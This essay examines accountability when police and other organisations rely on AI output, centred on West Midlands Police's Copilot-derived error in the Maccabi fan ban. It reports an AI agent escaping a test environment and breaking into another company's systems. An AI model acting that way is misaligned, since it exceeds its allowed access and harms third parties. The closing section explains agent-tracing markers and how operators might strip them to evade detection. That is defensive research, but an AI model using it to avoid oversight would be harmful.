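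Even without Copilot, the force would have had reasons for concern. It had intelligence that some local people intended to "arm themselves", it expected protests, and it remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. It might still have recommended a ban, perhaps for the Maccabi fans' own protection, or it might have kept them separate from everyone else. On the published evidence, AI seems more likely to have strengthened the case for the ban than to have created it.

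The headline of Harris's (2026) Sky News report, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, overstates the MPs' findings. The MPs found that the police had used false material from AI, but they found it "difficult to pinpoint" why the inaccurate account had taken hold.

The report of 24 October could still have helped keep the ban in place, because the group had promised to reassess the risks. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, says the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That can only apply to the second decision, because the first was made on 16 October, before the report.

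### The chief constable's denials

The force then gave Parliament a wrong account of its mistake. On 1 December, Guildford told the committee that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. On 6 January, he said the force did not use AI and had traced the match to a Google search.

He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. Three days later he added that he had learned of the Copilot search on 9 January. The force's football officer had indeed done a Google search, but the intelligence manager had also used Copilot.

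The committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford before the hearing on 6 January, and concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. But other people in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not examining the evidence himself.

In a Commons session reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's chair said the force had been considering AI at the time but had not authorised it. A leader can easily confuse what a force has authorised with what its staff have done. "We do not use AI" may have fairly described the force's policy, but the committee needed to know whether staff had used it.

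Before answering, Guildford's staff could have asked whoever did the research to show how they had found the match, and then searched for the earliest email that mentioned it, which was dated 5 September. A senior person who has to explain an investigation should ask for this kind of evidence, because a colleague's reassuring note may only repeat the mistake.

### Who has faced consequences

On the day of Cooke's letter, the home secretary told the Commons that she had lost confidence in Guildford. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* reports that she called the episode a "failure of leadership". Guildford had retired by 16 January, when the IOPC (2026) announced that his retirement did not end its interest in his actions.

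The IOPC opened an independent investigation on 19 January. It said the force had referred a senior officer and a staff member to it that day over the use of AI. By 26 August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct.

| Person or body | What they have to explain | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Former chief constable | Whether he ensured enough scrutiny of the report of 24 October | Retired; under investigation for possible gross misconduct |
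| Senior officer who led work on the report | Its accuracy and balance, and the handling of sensitive intelligence | Under investigation for possible gross misconduct |
| Staff member who researched the match | An allegation that they took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Under investigation for possible gross misconduct |
| Two other senior officers | Their oversight and impartiality | Under investigation for possible misconduct |
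| Safety Advisory Group | Why it did not challenge the police evidence more firmly | Criticised by the committee |
| Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force | Why he appeared to put defending the chief constable above holding him to account | Criticised by the committee |

The August announcement contained no findings against any of the five. The IOPC stressed that its notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

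Before the facts emerged, the commissioner told MPs that "accountability and liability" for the ban lay with the advisory group. The group had accepted what the police told it, and the police had relied on claims that nobody had properly checked, so each could blame someone else. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council's leader takes a better approach, calling the police the "key drivers" of the decision but accepting that the council also has work to do.

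If the inquiries had stopped at the staff member who allegedly used Copilot, that person could have become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had limited control over. They may bear considerable responsibility, since they could have checked the fixture. But they did not control the final report, the command structure or what the chief constable told Parliament. The officers in charge had more power and more opportunities to correct the error.

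Nobody could reverse the ban after the match, but the force could still correct the false claims. It had drawn on the report for its main messages to the media, and the report itself had leaked, so the force needed to correct its public statements and internal files as well as its evidence to Parliament. Otherwise another force planning for a Maccabi match might find the same claims and trust them because they came from the police.

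Those affected included the fans and Birmingham's Jewish community. The force had not consulted the community's local representatives before recommending the ban, and the acting chief constable met members of the community to apologise. A useful apology would express regret, state which claims were false and explain what the force had done to correct them.

### Blameless review and personal sanction

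Many software companies hold a blameless review after an outage. Participants explain what they did and what they knew, and the company agrees not to punish them for honest mistakes. The participants try to work out why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time and how to make it less likely.

The people who know most about a failure often have the most to lose by describing it. At the shop, the engineer recorded her reason for the rollback as "Errors started after the release". If that sentence costs her a bonus, she will write something less informative next time, and her colleagues will learn to do the same.

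A blameless review may let careless people off. It can also become an accountability sink if everyone agrees that "the process failed" and nobody has to change it. Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences, so a review that excludes them provides only part of that accountability. People who have lost a benefit or faced a criminal charge may reasonably want more than a list of lessons.

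Cooke wrote that he was inspecting the force's efficiency and effectiveness, not investigating individual officers, and that his inspection lacked the protections of the police conduct rules. He could therefore criticise record keeping and command without deciding whether any officer deserved punishment.

The separation also saved time. On 27 November the home secretary asked Cooke to examine the force's intelligence, and he reported his preliminary views seven weeks later. About seven months after opening its investigation, the IOPC announced that it had notified the five people, but it had still not decided whether any of them had a case to answer. Waiting that long to fix how a force checks its intelligence would be foolish.

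An interviewee told Cooke's inspectors plainly about Copilot, even though the chief constable had told them that the force had not used AI for the report. This is some evidence that people may be more open with an inspector than with their own leaders, though the interviewee might have told a conduct investigator the same thing. Staff will also have noticed that a referral over AI use came five days after Cooke's letter. Nobody should present this kind of inspection as a promise of immunity.

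An organisation should therefore explain before anything goes wrong how it will treat what people disclose:

| Conduct | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|
| Trusting a plausible answer after reasonable checks | Blameless review |
| Missing a check because there was no time or access | Blameless review of the engineer, and questions for whoever set the conditions |
| Using an unapproved AI tool and reporting it promptly | Review first, with discipline only if the person knew the rule and took a serious risk |
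| Repeatedly skipping a check after warnings | Conduct inquiry |
| Destroying records, or lying about the use of AI | Conduct inquiry, even if the original mistake was honest |

Accountability should not depend only on how bad the outcome was. Two engineers may roll back a release on equally thin evidence, and one may happen to be right. If only the other is disciplined, their colleagues will learn to hide bad outcomes instead of looking for better evidence.

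Different people should run the review and the conduct investigation. Conduct investigators should start from the original logs and emails and take their own statements, with whatever protections the employment rules provide. The company should also tell people that it cannot promise a court or regulator will never obtain what they say in the review.

### Court evidence and the Derbyshire allegations

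Criminal cases leave less room for a purely blameless approach, because a false or slanted document can affect someone's liberty. In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, the Court of Appeal criticised a police officer's use of Copilot to write a victim personal statement, which tells a sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. The officer uploaded the victim's interview and told Copilot that the aim was "to achieve the highest sentence" and make the reader weep (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*).

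The statement drew on things the victim had said, so comparing it with the interview might have revealed only that the writing was emotional. The prompt shows that the officer asked the model to write for emotional effect and to seek a longer sentence, so the main choice was the officer's rather than the model's.

Two inquiries concerning Derbyshire Constabulary involve unproven allegations. The first became public in June, in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The force had removed an officer from frontline duties and opened a criminal investigation into alleged perversion of the course of justice. The officer had allegedly used AI systems to create evidential material in several cases. At that point the police had made no arrests and said they were working with the Crown Prosecution Service.

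In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

An allegation that a detective relied on Copilot without checking the evidence is difficult to test from the finished case file. A detective who asked Copilot for a summary but read the original statements before deciding could write the same final note as one who copied Copilot's conclusion without opening the statements. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the prompts, the answers, the times of the decisions and a record of which documents the detective had opened.

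An investigator also has to find every affected case, because a prosecutor or defence lawyer may not know that an AI was used. Disciplining an officer would not correct a charging decision or a misleading statement. Someone has to review each case and tell the people involved, even if the conduct inquiry later clears the officer.

*Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reports that forces across England and Wales have received instructions to suspend certain uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. A pause can protect future cases before anyone has settled who was to blame, but it does not help people whose cases have already concluded.

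### When the logs are missing

Investigators don't always have the prompts, because someone may have used a private account or a company may have deleted the logs. Investigators should then first look for copies in emails, shared documents, browser histories and the records of the other party to the conversation. The email of 5 September showed when the Copilot search was made, and the Dutch police could give Cooke their own account of the meeting.

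Nian and colleagues describe experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method that uses the text itself to identify which of several AI agents wrote each part of a document. While an agent generates text, the software slightly alters the probabilities of its word choices according to a secret key. This leaves a pattern that readers cannot see but an auditor with the keys can test for.

The auditor's software moves along the text, scores each stretch against each agent's pattern, and marks where the author seems to change. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It can recover the order of the agents' passages in the document, but not the full pattern of messages between agents.

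In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, the method attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the baseline methods. Most attributions were still wrong or missing. Guessing at random among four to six agents who each wrote an equal share would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The baselines scored well below that, so the measure may require more than naming the right agent. Either way, nobody should face discipline based on such a result.

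The method works only if somebody installed it before the agents wrote the text. It also cannot show whether a passage is true, whether an agent broke a rule, or whether someone altered a record. It would have helped little in the West Midlands case, because officers who rewrite a claim in their own words would probably remove the pattern.

When an agent belongs to someone outside the affected organization, each side may know only part of what happened. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Neither company had a full account of the incident until they combined their investigations.

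Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make this connection faster by using a canary, a distinctive marker that the agent will read. Suppose an unknown agent floods the online shop's customer service chat with refund requests. The shop can see the messages but not the account behind them. The tracing would take four steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, adds an unusual reference code to the shop's reply.
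2. The investigator notes when the agent receives it, and asks AI companies to search their logs for a short period around that time.
3. Each company looks for the code in the text that its customers' agents sent to its models.
4. A company that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or give the details to the investigator, with a legal order where necessary.

The search takes place inside the AI company, so the investigator does not see other customers' conversations. In the researchers' tests, such codes gave near-perfect detection when the agent's operator was not trying to hide.

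A malicious operator could remove the code by having software rewrite every incoming message. The researchers therefore also use properties that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood combined with a particular topic. A combination of these properties can be distinctive even if each one is common. The investigator secretly selects *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the AI company reports any session that contains at least *m* of them.

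In the conversation tests, the list had 30 properties, and one version used five at a time, which allows 142,506 combinations. Suppose the company requires four of the five. The operator can escape by removing two of them, but doesn't know which five to look for. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to remove 27 of the 30 properties from everything the agent reads, so that only three remain. An agent that has lost so much of a conversation will struggle to reply sensibly.

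The method cannot trace an agent whose AI model runs on computers that the operator controls, because no outside company has logs to search. When an outside company does run the model, the method works only if the company keeps logs and cooperates, and if the agent reads the marker. A match identifies an account, but someone still has to establish who controlled it and what instructions they gave.

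If the agent has already gone, the shop may not need to have planted a marker. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough passage can serve as one if it was unique at the time. An ordinary reply containing a customer's order number and a few particular sentences might qualify. The shop would need to have saved the reply's exact wording and the time it was sent, and to ask the AI company before it deletes its own copy.
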